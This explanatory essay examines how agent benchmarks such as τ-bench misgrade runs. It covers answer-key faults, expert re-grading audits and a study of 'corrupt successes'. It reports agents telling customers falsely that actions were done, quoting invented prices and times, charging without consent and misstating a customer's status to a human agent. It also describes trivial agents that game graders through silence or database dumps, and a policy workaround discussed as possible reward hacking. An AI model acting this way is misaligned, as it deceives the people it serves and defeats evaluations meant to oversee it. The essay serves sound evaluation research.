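Medical statisticians call this rule "believe the negative", because it counts a patient as ill only if two tests are both positive. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) gives the same bounds and works through hypothetical data on lung cancer. CT detected about 68% of the cancers and MRI 60%. CT gave false alarms in 29% of healthy patients and MRI in 38%. Requiring both to be positive cut false alarms to 9% but detected only 37% of the cancers.

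The bounds extend to any number of checks, since each new one can only turn passes into failures. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the verdicts of all the checks a task declares. For four systems, grading only the agent's replies gave success rates 10.5 to 11 percentage points higher than the full rule did, which they describe as overestimation. Because the verdicts are multiplied, the reply-only rate cannot be lower than the full rule's, however good or bad the added checks are. The size of the gap shows how many runs the added checks removed, but only expert readers could judge how many of those runs deserved to fail. Banerjee and colleagues list expert validation among their planned extensions.

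### A worked example

In this invented example, experts read 100 runs and judge 60 good and 40 bad. The final-state check fails 6 good runs and passes 12 bad ones. The call check fails 10 good runs and passes 15 bad ones.

Given these figures, the joint check must have between 0 and 12 false passes and between 10 and 16 false failures, depending on how many errors the two checks share. For example, if both checks fail the same 4 good runs and pass the same 8 bad runs, the joint check has 6 + 10 − 4 = 12 false failures and 8 false passes.

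| Rule | False failures | False passes | Wrong verdicts | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | 6 | 12 | 18 | 66% |
| Call check | 10 | 15 | 25 | 65% |
| Joint check | 12 | 8 | 20 | 56% |

The joint check gives more wrong verdicts than the final-state check alone. Its reported pass rate is still closer to the true 60%, because its false passes and false failures partly cancel out. A plausible overall pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

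Compared with the final-state check, the joint check removes 4 false passes and adds 6 false failures, so it is the better choice if a false pass does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false failure. A bank deciding whether to let an agent move money would probably accept that exchange, but a researcher comparing two models might not, especially if one of them tends to use valid routes that the reference solution lacks.

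### One answer key behind two checks

If the two checks made their errors independently, the joint check in this example would pass 40 × (12/40) × (15/40) = 4.5 bad runs on average, not 8. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) report in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that the performance of a pair of medical tests depends on how their results correlate among ill patients and, separately, among healthy ones. For graders, this means that a joint check works best when the two checks wrongly reject the same good runs but wrongly accept different bad ones.

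In agent benchmarks, both answer keys often come from a single reference solution, so an error in that solution can affect both checks. Liu and colleagues, for example, derive both keys this way in *EgoBench*.

Suppose whoever wrote Dana's task misreads the request and records a refund for the cable. The call check then requires that refund, and the target database contains one for $12.00. Both checks fail an agent that correctly refunds the headphones and pass one that refunds the cable. Agreement between the checks therefore adds no evidence about whether the key is right.

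Careful annotation makes such mistakes rarer. In *EgoBench*, two people annotated each task independently and agreed in 96.92% of cases, and the researchers settled the rest. But any error that remains still affects both checks.

The agent's calls and the reference calls also run on the same tools, so neither check can catch a correct call that a tool carries out wrongly in both databases. For example, issue_refund might have a fault that sends every refund to a gift card, whatever payment method the agent specifies. An agent that correctly requests a refund to Dana's credit card passes the call check. It also passes the state check, because the reference calls put the money on the gift card in the target database too.

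A developer can make the keys more independent by writing the required final state separately and then testing whether the reference calls reach it. Banerjee and colleagues do this for their state checks, which lets them find contradictions between the calls and the required records before they test any agent. A misreading that affects both would go undetected unless a second person wrote the required state from the original request and policy.

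### What neither check covers

Neither check examines the conversation, which contains Dana's consent, or tests whether the agent's messages are true. An agent that made both lookups in Raj Sanchez's task could therefore pass even if it falsely told him that it had cancelled the flight. Real runs contain violations of this sort, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt successes".

Passing both checks also cannot establish why the agent took an action. A trajectory may show that the agent read Dana's order before issuing the refund, but the agent could have ignored the result and guessed the item. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from tool faults, acknowledges that its checker scores whether the final result is consistent, not whether the action depended on what the agent had read. To test for dependence, an experimenter would have to change the information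 and see whether the agent's action changed too.

Some effects never reach the database. If a tool sends emails without storing copies, an unwanted email leaves the final state unchanged, and a call check that allows extra calls does not catch it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead checks the record of calls for unauthorised writes.

An unordered call check also ignores sequence, so it passes the run that paid Dana before identifying her. This gap may matter less often than the others. *MANTRA* (2026), which tests agents against procedures in written manuals, reports that agents rarely made the right calls in the wrong order. The two largest categories of failure made up 76% of the total and consisted mostly of required calls that the agent never made. An unordered check can catch those omissions.

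Developers can add checks for some of these requirements. The ThinkingBox paper, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), adds written criteria for the final response in 30 cases, because the database alone can't show what the agent told the user. But each added check has the same limits and may reject more good runs.

### What repeated attempts do to grading errors

The effect of a false failure on pass^k depends on whether it strikes at random or always hits the same task. Let f_t be the probability that the grader fails a good run of task t. For an agent that never makes a mistake, and with independent attempts,

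pass^k = average over tasks of (1 − f_t)^k

If every task has f_t = 0.05, the score is 0.95^k and falls with each additional attempt. If instead 5% of the tasks have a wrong answer key that rejects every good run, f_t is 1 for those tasks and 0 for the others. The score is then 95% at any k, because the agent already fails those tasks on the first attempt.

| k | Random false failures in 5% of runs | Wrong key in 5% of tasks |
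|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 81% | 95% |
| 8 | 66% | 95% |

Any other pattern with the same average error rate falls between these columns, because (1 − f)^k is a convex function of f. The score with one attempt can't distinguish these patterns.

An error rate of 5% is realistic. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, reports that a review of 168 runs found nine, or 5.4%, that the graders had wrongly failed. Those graders don't use the database checks described here. The 168 runs include some that deserved to fail, so the rate among correct runs, which is what f_t measures, must be higher than 5.4%.

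Actual scores often show a mixture of the two patterns. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.53% over three rounds of *CRM-Agent-Bench*. If every task had the same independent chance of failure in each round, its pass^3 would have been about 63%. If the same tasks had failed every time, its pass^3 would have equalled the average. Its actual pass^3 was 78.20%, so the failures clustered by task. A wrong answer key would produce such clusters, but so would tasks that are too hard for the model.

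Repeated runs can at least show a developer which tasks to inspect. Yao and colleagues ran each τ-bench retail task more than 40 times with one agent and inspected every task with a success rate at or near zero. This is a good way to find wrong answer keys, but it is much less useful for finding a grader that occasionally rejects a good run of any task.

Requiring reference calls adds another source of random false failures, because harmless variation between runs can lower the measured reliability. Suppose an agent handles Dana's request perfectly but identifies her by email in half its runs and by name and postcode in the other half. Under the final-state check, its pass^8 on this task is 100%. Under the joint check, all eight runs must use email to match the reference calls, so pass^8 falls to 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

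False passes inflate pass^k when an agent breaks the same rule in every trial. An agent that never asks for consent, but makes all the reference calls and leaves the database in the correct state, would score 100% at every k. Its pass^k should be zero because the shop's policy requires consent.

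## Experts re-grading the same runs

To find out how often a grader is wrong, someone has to re-grade the same runs independently. In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published an audit of four benchmarks in which three expert annotators read the complete records of 496 runs and decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. Their verdict differed from the official one in 92 runs, or 18.5%.

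BFCL v4 and τ²-bench grade agents mainly with code, while MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench use language models as judges. The latter two give agents large collections of tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.

| Benchmark | Grader | Agent | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Mainly code | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
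| MCP-Atlas | Language model | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Code | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

These rates can't be used to rank the graders, because each benchmark had only one agent, and its runs reveal only the faults that its behaviour triggers. If Kimi K2.6 never looks customers up by name and postcode, its runs can't show that a grader rejects that lookup. The samples are also small. With 11 errors in 112 runs, the true rate for τ²-bench could plausibly be from 6% to 17%.

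The experts' verdicts are uncertain too. The review took 89 hours, an average of 10.8 minutes per run, so if all three annotators read every run, each spent less than four minutes on a typical one. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how often the three disagreed before they settled on a verdict. They also propose a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which gives them some incentive to find fault with the existing ones.

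The 11 errors on τ²-bench were eight false failures and three false passes, so the official score was five runs, or 4.5 percentage points, lower than the experts' score. The experts may have accepted runs like Dana's refund without consent, so there could be more than three false passes under a stricter reading of the policy.

Anyone who wants to correct a score needs this division as well as the overall error rate. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a checklist for people who build such tests, illustrate one way to correct a score p₀ when a share e of the answer keys is wrong:

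p = e + (1 − 2e) p₀

The formula assumes that passes and failures are equally likely to be wrong. With e = 9.8%, it would lower an official score of 80% to about 74%. Correcting eight false failures and three false passes in 112 runs would instead raise that score to 84.5%.

### Differences that don't matter to the task

Vaghasiya and colleagues looked closely at 50 of BFCL's long conversations. The official grader had failed 25 of them, five because the agent made no call in a turn where the reference solution had one, and 20 because the state didn't match.

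Some of the 20 agents had left out a required action. Other runs failed because the program compares whole objects, even though the states differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. The grader also stops at the first turn that fails, so it can fail an agent that would have corrected its mistake a turn later. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 failures were undeserved.

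A final-state check makes the same kind of error when a record contains a detail that the customer left open. In *SABER*, an Amazon study of why agents fail, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found several examples in τ-bench. In two retail tasks, the agent had to give a reason for cancelling an order. The policy allowed either "ordered by mistake" or "no longer needed", but the target database contained only one of them. In an airline task, the agent could book a flight with no checked bags or with three free ones, but only the booking without bags matched the target.

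### A permitted route that the answer key excluded

Other false failures occur because the answer key allows only one way to handle the request. Comparing databases doesn't prevent these failures when a valid alternative leads to different records.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, describes such a case in τ²-bench. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on basic economy, and the benchmark's correct response is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy lets any customer change cabin, and that customers in other cabins may change their flights. It upgraded the ticket and then moved the flights, and the grader failed the run.

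The case for calling that verdict a false failure is fairly strong, though it depends on how one reads the policy. The policy explicitly permits each step, and the customer pays for the upgrade. Cuadron and colleagues also describe upgrading before changing flights as the policy's own rule in another airline task. Anthropic calls the route legitimate, but adds that in other contexts a clever way around a constraint could count as reward hacking, which means exploiting a rule in a way its author didn't intend. An airline might well object that it sells basic economy cheaply because those tickets can't be changed.

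A less resourceful model would have refused and passed. Errors like this mostly affect agents that are good at finding options, so they can become more common as models improve.

### The right answer and the wrong string

Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a τ²-bench case in which a user asks the agent to cancel two reservations, XEHM4B and 59XX6W, and wants to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, so the agent reports $708. The final database matches the target, and the agent makes all five expected calls.

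The run still failed, because the communication check searched the agent's reply for the substring "1628". The answer key was wrong, since that figure includes flights the user had just asked the agent to cancel. A joint check of calls and state alone would have passed the agent.

The same test can also reject a correct answer even when the key is correct. If the key stores "1628" and the agent writes "$1,628", a literal search won't find a match unless the program removes the comma first.

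Vaghasiya and colleagues list this case under retail, but it concerns flights, and Cuadron and colleagues list reservation XEHM4B among the airline tasks. Either the 112 retail runs include some airline runs or the example comes from another sample. Either way, the τ²-bench figures are a little less certain.

Cuadron and colleagues also object to the original reference solution's upgrade of XEHM4B to economy before the cancellation, because they think the policy requires an upgrade to business. If the target database still contained the economy upgrade when Vaghasiya and colleagues ran their audit, the experts in that audit passed a run that Cuadron and colleagues would have failed.

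### Repairing the answer keys

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand. They estimate that faulty answer keys capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also say τ²-bench inherited the faults.

In one retail task, the policy requires exchanges to be for a different version of the product, but the reference solution exchanged an item for itself. In one airline task, the reference solution sent a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows a certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither. Grading against a wrong reference solution like these fails an agent that follows the policy and passes one that breaks it.

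The simulated user's instructions were also incomplete in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two cards on file, only one of which matched the target database state.

The corrected version, τ-bench Verified, revises the reference solutions of 24 airline tasks and 18 retail tasks and fills in the missing instructions. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions and averaged three runs of each:

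| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks. Some of its gain comes from clearer instructions, which make a task easier, rather than from better grading. Even so, we can evidently learn little about which model is better from a difference of a few points on the original airline tasks.

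There were fewer wrong verdicts than corrections. At least six of the 18 retail corrections only allow independent calls in another order, or replace or remove a call that doesn't change data. One lets the agent cancel two orders in either sequence. τ-bench compares final databases, so it should already have passed those runs.

Some corrections are open to dispute. In one task, a customer named Raj Sanchez says that another representative approved his cancellation. The original solution contained only lookups, and Cuadron and colleagues added the cancellation "to reflect the user's prior approval". If the agent can't verify that approval, the corrected solution rewards it for believing any customer who makes the same claim.

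Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard that cites the SABER paper, drops the 24 airline tasks with known issues. These include wrong passenger details, keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous descriptions, and past dates that make the requested action impossible. SABER also made 24 airline corrections, so Princeton's list probably isn't independent confirmation.

The scores fit the diagnosis. The 13 agents on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which keeps all 50 tasks, average 44.4%, while the 13 on the clean list average 62.0%. If they are the same agents, they passed only about 25% of the 24 excluded tasks. Those tasks may also have been harder, and because some of their answer keys are wrong, some of those passes may be false.

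In March 2026, the maintainers of Yao and colleagues' benchmark released τ³-bench, a version with corrected tasks. According to the project's description of the release, they removed incorrect expected actions, clarified instructions, corrected impossible constraints and added missing fallback behaviour. They credit the analysis in SABER, and Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says that many of the revisions came from the community. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't specify whether their audit, published four months later, used the corrected tasks. If it didn't, the maintainers may already have fixed some of the errors it reports.

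### Passing without doing the work

In one of the three false passes in τ²-bench, a customer asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The run passes because the unchanged database matches the target and no other criterion requires a return.

The experts called this a failure, but the key may be right. An unchanged target means the reference solution contained no return, and the task's author may have intended that. Cuadron and colleagues corrected two retail tasks in which the agent looks up two orders and then transfers the customer because of how the refund would be paid. The original solution returned some items before the transfer. Cuadron and colleagues removed the return because they held that the agent should make no irreversible changes once the customer asks for a human. Under their key, transferring such a customer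 without returning anything is correct. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't describe the rest of the customer's instructions in their task, so it isn't clear whether the same reasoning applies.

Zhu and colleagues tested the weakness with an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts an unchanged database as success. A GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks.

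They built a second agent that pastes the entire database into its reply. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required strings are text copied from the database, so the agent passes the communication check without selecting the relevant information. These tasks and the impossible ones together give it a score of 40% on the airline set.

In *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code that accompanies the paper, UIUC Kang Lab announces a patch that stops the silent agent from scoring as high as 38%. Later versions still have the underlying weakness, as Emma Kim's task in τ³-bench shows.

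The 38% is the score an agent can get without any of the abilities the benchmark is meant to test. It doesn't measure how often real agents pass falsely, since no developer would enter an agent that never replies. Zhu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark publish the score of such a trivial agent. The audit that found three false passes covered retail tasks, only 6% of which reward inaction, so a similar audit of the airline tasks might well find more.

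### What a regression on write calls measures

Cuadron and colleagues also used τ-bench to study which deviations from a successful run go along with failure. They counted the read and write calls in each run and compared the counts with those of a successful reference run. If d_w is the difference in the number of write calls and d_r the difference in the number of read calls, ignoring signs, their logistic regression has the form

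log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b_w d_w + b_r d_r

where p is the probability that the run succeeds. The results are easier to read as odds ratios, the factor by which one more call of difference multiplies the odds of success.

| Model and tasks | Odds ratio, write calls | Odds ratio, read calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.13 | 0.96 (not significant) |
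| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5, retail | 0.35 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 0.45 | 0.98 (not significant) |

If a Claude Sonnet 4 run on an airline task had an 80% chance of success, one write call too many or too few would reduce that chance to about 14%, while the same error with a read call would reduce it only to about 76%. Write calls make up 14–18% of all steps, so Cuadron and colleagues conclude that a small share of an agent's actions accounts for most of the risk.

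That conclusion is plausible, but the regression is weaker evidence for it than it looks. It defines success by the original τ-bench grader, whose answer keys the same paper sets out to correct. That grader compares final databases, which read calls can't change and an extra write call usually does. Much of the contrast between the two columns therefore follows from the grading rule. An agent that skipped a required identity check would differ from the reference by one read call, and the grader wouldn't penalize it.

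False failures add to the effect. If the data had included Claude Opus 4.5's upgrade and flight change, that run would have counted as a failure with two surplus write calls. d_w also depends only on the number of write calls, so it would be zero if an agent in Dana's shop refunded the cable instead of the headphones.

An experiment in SABER provides better evidence. It tests a safeguard, also called SABER, that reminds the agent of the rules before each write call, asks the user to confirm the call, and trims old parts of the conversation. On the corrected airline tasks, the safeguard raised Qwen3-Thinking's score from 58.5% to 78.2%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.1% to 80.3% and GPT-5's from 78.9% to 82.0%. On the corrected retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell slightly, from 82.3% to 81.0%. The gains suggest that attention to write calls prevents some wrong changes. But an agent that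 would have made the right change anyway gets the same score from a final-state check whether or not it asks for consent.

### Audits of other agent benchmarks

Similar problems turn up outside customer service. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems, such as ambiguous instructions, missing software or incorrect answers, in 25.7% of all the tasks and in 20.6% of the 3,337 that test agents and tool use.

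The model identified these suspected task faults without seeing any runs, so they aren't directly comparable with the 18.5% of verdicts that the expert audit found wrong. Some are also false alarms. When Wang and colleagues compared an older model's findings with faults that people had identified in three benchmarks, between 41% and 58% matched exactly. At least one of the human lists was incomplete, so some of the unmatched findings may be real. Even if only half of the flagged tool-use tasks were faulty, the rate of faulty tasks would be about 10%.

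Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had graded as failures, all by agents that operate websites and desktop programs through the screen. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including all those on which the models disagreed. According to the final labels, the benchmark caused 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it. In the other seven, the task was broken, for example because a search engine no longer worked.

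The causes of these grading errors resemble those in the tool-calling benchmarks. WebArena, a set of website tasks, wrongly failed five of 23 runs because it matched answers too literally. OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, wrongly failed eight of 57 because its state checks missed valid solutions. Of the five benchmarks, WorkArena is the closest to τ-bench's database checks because it checks business records. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts among its 24 runs, but that result is still compatible with a true error rate as high as 14% because there were so few runs.

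Dong and colleagues also report how much the reviewers disagreed, which is missing from the audit of 496 runs. The two human groups gave the same label to 85.6% of the runs they both read. One group blamed the benchmark for 20.2% of those failures and the other for 13.5%. The sample was harder than average because it contained all the runs on which the models had disagreed. Even so, a difference of almost seven points between careful reviewers is large compared with the error rates these audits are meant to measure.

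## Rereading runs that passed

The experts who found three false passes among τ²-bench's retail runs judged whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. A stricter reader would also check whether the agent told the truth and followed the policy.

In March 2026, Hongliu Cao, Ilias Driouich and Eoin Thomas of Amadeus, which makes software for airlines and travel agencies, published a rereading of this kind, *Beyond Task Completion*. They report that 27–78% of the runs that τ-bench passed contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the type of task. They call these runs corrupt successes.

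### Six tests and a gate

The Procedure-Aware Evaluation method compares what the agent read (including the written policy and the results of its tool calls), what it said and what it did. Four tests check for contradictions among these, and two more assess how well the agent served the customer.

| Test | What has to agree | A violation in Dana's shop |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance (I_pc) | The policy and the agent's conduct | Issuing the refund before Dana says yes |
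| Policy faithfulness (I_pf) | The policy and what the agent says about it | Telling her that refunds go only to gift cards |
| Execution consistency (I_ec) | The agent's claims about its actions and its tool calls | Saying "I've refunded you" without calling issue_refund |
| Data faithfulness (I_df) | Tool results and what the agent reports | Quoting $95.90 for the $59.90 headphones |
| Intent adherence (I_intent) | The customer's stated wishes and what the agent does about them | Choosing a gift card after she asked for her credit card |
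| Question fulfilment (I_qf) | The customer's questions and the agent's answers | Ignoring her question about when the money will arrive |

Each test gives a run 1 if it has no violation of that kind and 0 if it has any. The gate then multiplies the six results with the benchmark's own verdict, U:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

A corrupt success is a run with U = 1 and U′ = 0. Cao and colleagues also scored tone, privacy and whether the agent used the right customer's account, but they left these out of the gate because all the models scored perfectly on them.

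### How many passes the gate removed

GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the airline and retail tasks four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. Cao and colleagues apparently used τ²-bench's version of the tasks, since the task records they quote list several reward criteria. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It received the policy, the answer key and the full transcript, and had to name the turn in which each violation occurred.

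| Model and tasks | Pass rate | After the gate | Share of passes removed | pass^4 | pass^4 after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
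| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral is seven points ahead of Kimi by the original score but 11 points behind after the rereading. A shop that chose between them by the original score would get the agent that more often breaks rules while reaching the right result. The order on the airline tasks stays the same.

The gate reduces pass^4 more sharply because one violation in any of the four runs disqualifies a task. Violations seem to recur on some tasks and to be rare on others. If they had affected a random 27% of GPT-5's retail passes, only about 28% (0.73⁴) of the tasks it passed four times would have had four clean runs. The actual share was about 41% (24/58).

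### Three airline runs

A simulated customer named James Taylor wants to replace a one-stop flight from Las Vegas to Houston with a nonstop one. Kimi offers to put the refund on his travel certificate, although the airline accepts only gift cards and credit cards for flight changes. James chooses the certificate and confirms. The tool rejects Kimi's call, and Kimi repeats it with James's gift card without asking him. The second call changes the flight and refunds $414 to the gift card, and Kimi tells James afterwards.

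The reference solution contains one write call, which changes the flights and specifies the same gift card. Kimi's only successful write call matches it, and the final database matches the one the reference solution produces. A joint check that allows extra calls would therefore pass the run. A check that forbids extra calls would fail it because of the rejected call, but would also fail an agent that stopped after the error, asked James about the gift card and then made the change.

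This violation is real but fairly mild. Cao and colleagues describe it as charging the wrong payment method, but the airline was paying James, and the gift card was the only other payment method in his profile. He did lose the chance to call off the change. Kimi made the same switch with another customer and also told him that his flight left at 5 p.m., when the tool result showed 23:00. That run passed too, although a traveller who believed the agent would have reached the airport six hours early.

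The next customer, Omar Rossi, wants to upgrade a basic economy ticket to economy, put it in his own name and add three bags. Without looking up the economy fare, Mistral gives him an original price of $131, an "estimated" new price of $200 and a difference of $69. Omar agrees to pay $69 from his gift card, but the tool charges the card $209.

Here the reference solution has three write calls, for the cabin, the passenger and the bags. Mistral makes all three correctly, and the final database matches the target. The upgrade call doesn't include a price, because the tool calculates the charge. Comparing every call in the run with the reference therefore would not reveal that Omar had agreed to a different amount.

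The $131 that Cao and colleagues say Mistral invented seems to be the price the tool itself started from, because the new fares came to $340 and the tool charged $209, which is exactly $340 less $131. Cao and colleagues note that the booking record shows a payment of $161, but the other $30 may be travel insurance, which this airline sells for $30 per passenger. They also say that the lower figure made the upgrade look cheaper, but a lower starting price would make it look more expensive: the difference from $200, the figure Mistral did get wrong, is $69 with a starting price of $131 and only $39 with $161.

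Either way, Mistral failed to get Omar's consent to the price, because he agreed to $69 and was charged $209. Mistral reported the $209 after the charge, so the paper is wrong to claim that he left the conversation believing he had paid $69. But the policy requires the agent to give the details before it changes the booking.

The third customer, Liam Khan, wants business class for three passengers on a round trip, provided it costs no more than $1,000 extra. The flights Mistral finds cost $1,197 per passenger, or $3,591 in all. Liam has already paid $1,671, so the upgrade would cost another $1,920. Mistral gives $1,197 as the total for all three passengers and $474 as the extra cost. The $474 is $1,671 minus $1,197, so by Mistral's figures the airline would owe Liam that amount as a refund. He asks whether $474 covers everyone, gets a yes, and tells Mistral to go ahead.

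Mistral never makes the change. The target database is the same as the starting one, and the reference solution contains no calls, so this run would pass a joint check too. Cao and colleagues count the missing upgrade as a broken promise. But the simulated customer's last message contained both his consent and the marker that ends the conversation, so Mistral had no turn left to make the upgrade. The false price is Mistral's error, and it is enough to make the run a corrupt success.

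A joint check would catch some of the other runs. Kimi passed one attempt at the task in which Raj Sanchez wants to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. It looked at three of his five reservations, mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the one he meant, and included that mistake in the summary when it transferred him to a human. The database didn't change, so the run passed. A call check would have failed it because the reference solution looks up the correct reservation and Kimi never did.

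GPT-5 made a less visible mistake when transferring a customer to a human agent. The customer, Mei Brown, insisted she was a Gold member, but the tool result showed a regular membership. GPT-5 still called her a "Gold member" in its summary for the human agent, who might then have granted her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The false statement is in a tool call, but the answer key covers only the lookup of her profile and the unchanged database.

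### When the benchmark is at fault

Some of these passes point to faults in the task or the simulated customer. In one run, the customer, Sophia Taylor, has a family emergency and wants to cancel a basic economy ticket to Phoenix, which the policy doesn't allow because she has no insurance. GPT-5 correctly refuses to cancel the ticket, move it to another date or add insurance. It then offers her a new ticket for the date she wants, at $186. Sophia accepts, but her message also ends the conversation, so GPT-5 never makes the booking and the run passes.

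With one more turn, GPT-5 would presumably have booked the flight and failed, because the target database contains no new booking. The task record also includes two natural-language assertions, which require only that the agent not cancel the old reservation or change its flights. A new booking would satisfy both assertions but fail the database check, so the task's reward signals contradict each other.

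Cao and colleagues agree with the assertions' result, because the policy lets agents sell new tickets and GPT-5 followed the booking rules. That seems right, although the task's author may have meant only to test whether the agent could hold firm. In another GPT-5 run, a widower confirmed a $771 booking and the conversation ended the same way.

Sophia's run remains a corrupt success for a different reason. She had said she didn't want a transfer under any circumstances, but GPT-5 called the transfer tool.

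Mistral passed the same task but behaved much worse. It promised to cancel the ticket, offered Sophia a $100 certificate she wasn't entitled to, and quoted a flight it had never looked up. She accepted the cancellation, but her message again ended the conversation before the agent could act, and the database check gave both runs full marks.

Faulty answer keys probably explain some other corrupt successes. Mistral's listed violations include a cancellation for a reason the policy doesn't accept and a change of destination from LaGuardia to JFK, which the policy forbids. If the agent really made those changes and its database still matched the target, the reference solution must have made them too. Princeton HAL found such keys in the original airline tasks, including some that cancel flights the policy doesn't let the agent cancel. Mistral still broke a rule in such a task, but the remedy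 is to correct the key.

### Checking the judge

A language model found all these violations, and language-model judges make mistakes of their own. Cao and colleagues tested theirs in three ways.

The judge had reported 238 unnecessary or forbidden tool calls. As a first test, a program checked whether each run contained any call that the reference solution lacked, and about 90% did. This is weak support for the judge's reports, because an extra call can be legitimate. For example, looking Dana up by name instead of email would count as confirming a violation.

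The researchers also checked a random sample of 150 findings of other kinds by hand and confirmed 134 (89.3%). They reread all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral (93.8–95.2% per model).

With 50 airline tasks and four attempts at each, the pass rates imply about 120 passes for GPT-5, 96 for Kimi and 80 for Mistral. Removing the seven false alarms lowers the share of corrupt successes from 27% to 25% for GPT-5, from 38% to 35% for Kimi and from 78% to 75% for Mistral. If the manual review was sound, the judge's false alarms therefore explain little of the result.

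The readers in that review started from the judge's accusations, which may have made them more likely to agree, and the paper doesn't report whether two people read each run independently. Some individual findings are also wrong, even in runs that deserve the label. For example, the paper says Mistral invented a rule when it told Sophia that customers can add insurance only at the time of booking. The airline's policy contains that rule, and the paper treats GPT-5's refusal to add insurance later in the same task as correct.

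The passing runs in which the judge found no violations were not reread either, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own runs. If GPT-5 missed its own mistakes more often than those of the other two models, the manual review would not have revealed the difference.

Human readers can disagree about bad passes too. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language-model judges to reread passing runs from five other agent benchmarks. Two of the researchers also independently labelled whether the passes in a sample of 39 runs were legitimate. They agreed on 34, and the same researcher was stricter on each of the other five.

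### Trivial and grave violations

The gate treats every violation alike. In one finding, Kimi said that basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that the customer could upgrade the cabin. That disqualifies a run, just as charging a customer three times the agreed price does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

Their breakdown of the airline passes gives some idea of what the total contains. A run can appear in more than one row.

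| Kind of violation | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| Policy faithfulness | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Execution consistency | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Data faithfulness | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| Intent or unanswered questions | 4 | 1 | 6 |

More than half of the 178 findings are false or unsupported statements about the policy or the data, ranging from a missing exception to a wrong departure time. A stricter check of the tool calls wouldn't catch these, because they are in the agent's messages. The execution findings overstate the agents' errors, since four of Mistral's 14 happened because the simulated customer left early.

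Policy compliance is the narrowest of these categories and the closest to what an airline would call breaking its rules. Policy violations appeared in about 11% of the airline runs that GPT-5 passed, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's. Even these figures include unnecessary transfers to a human and offers that the agent never carried out.

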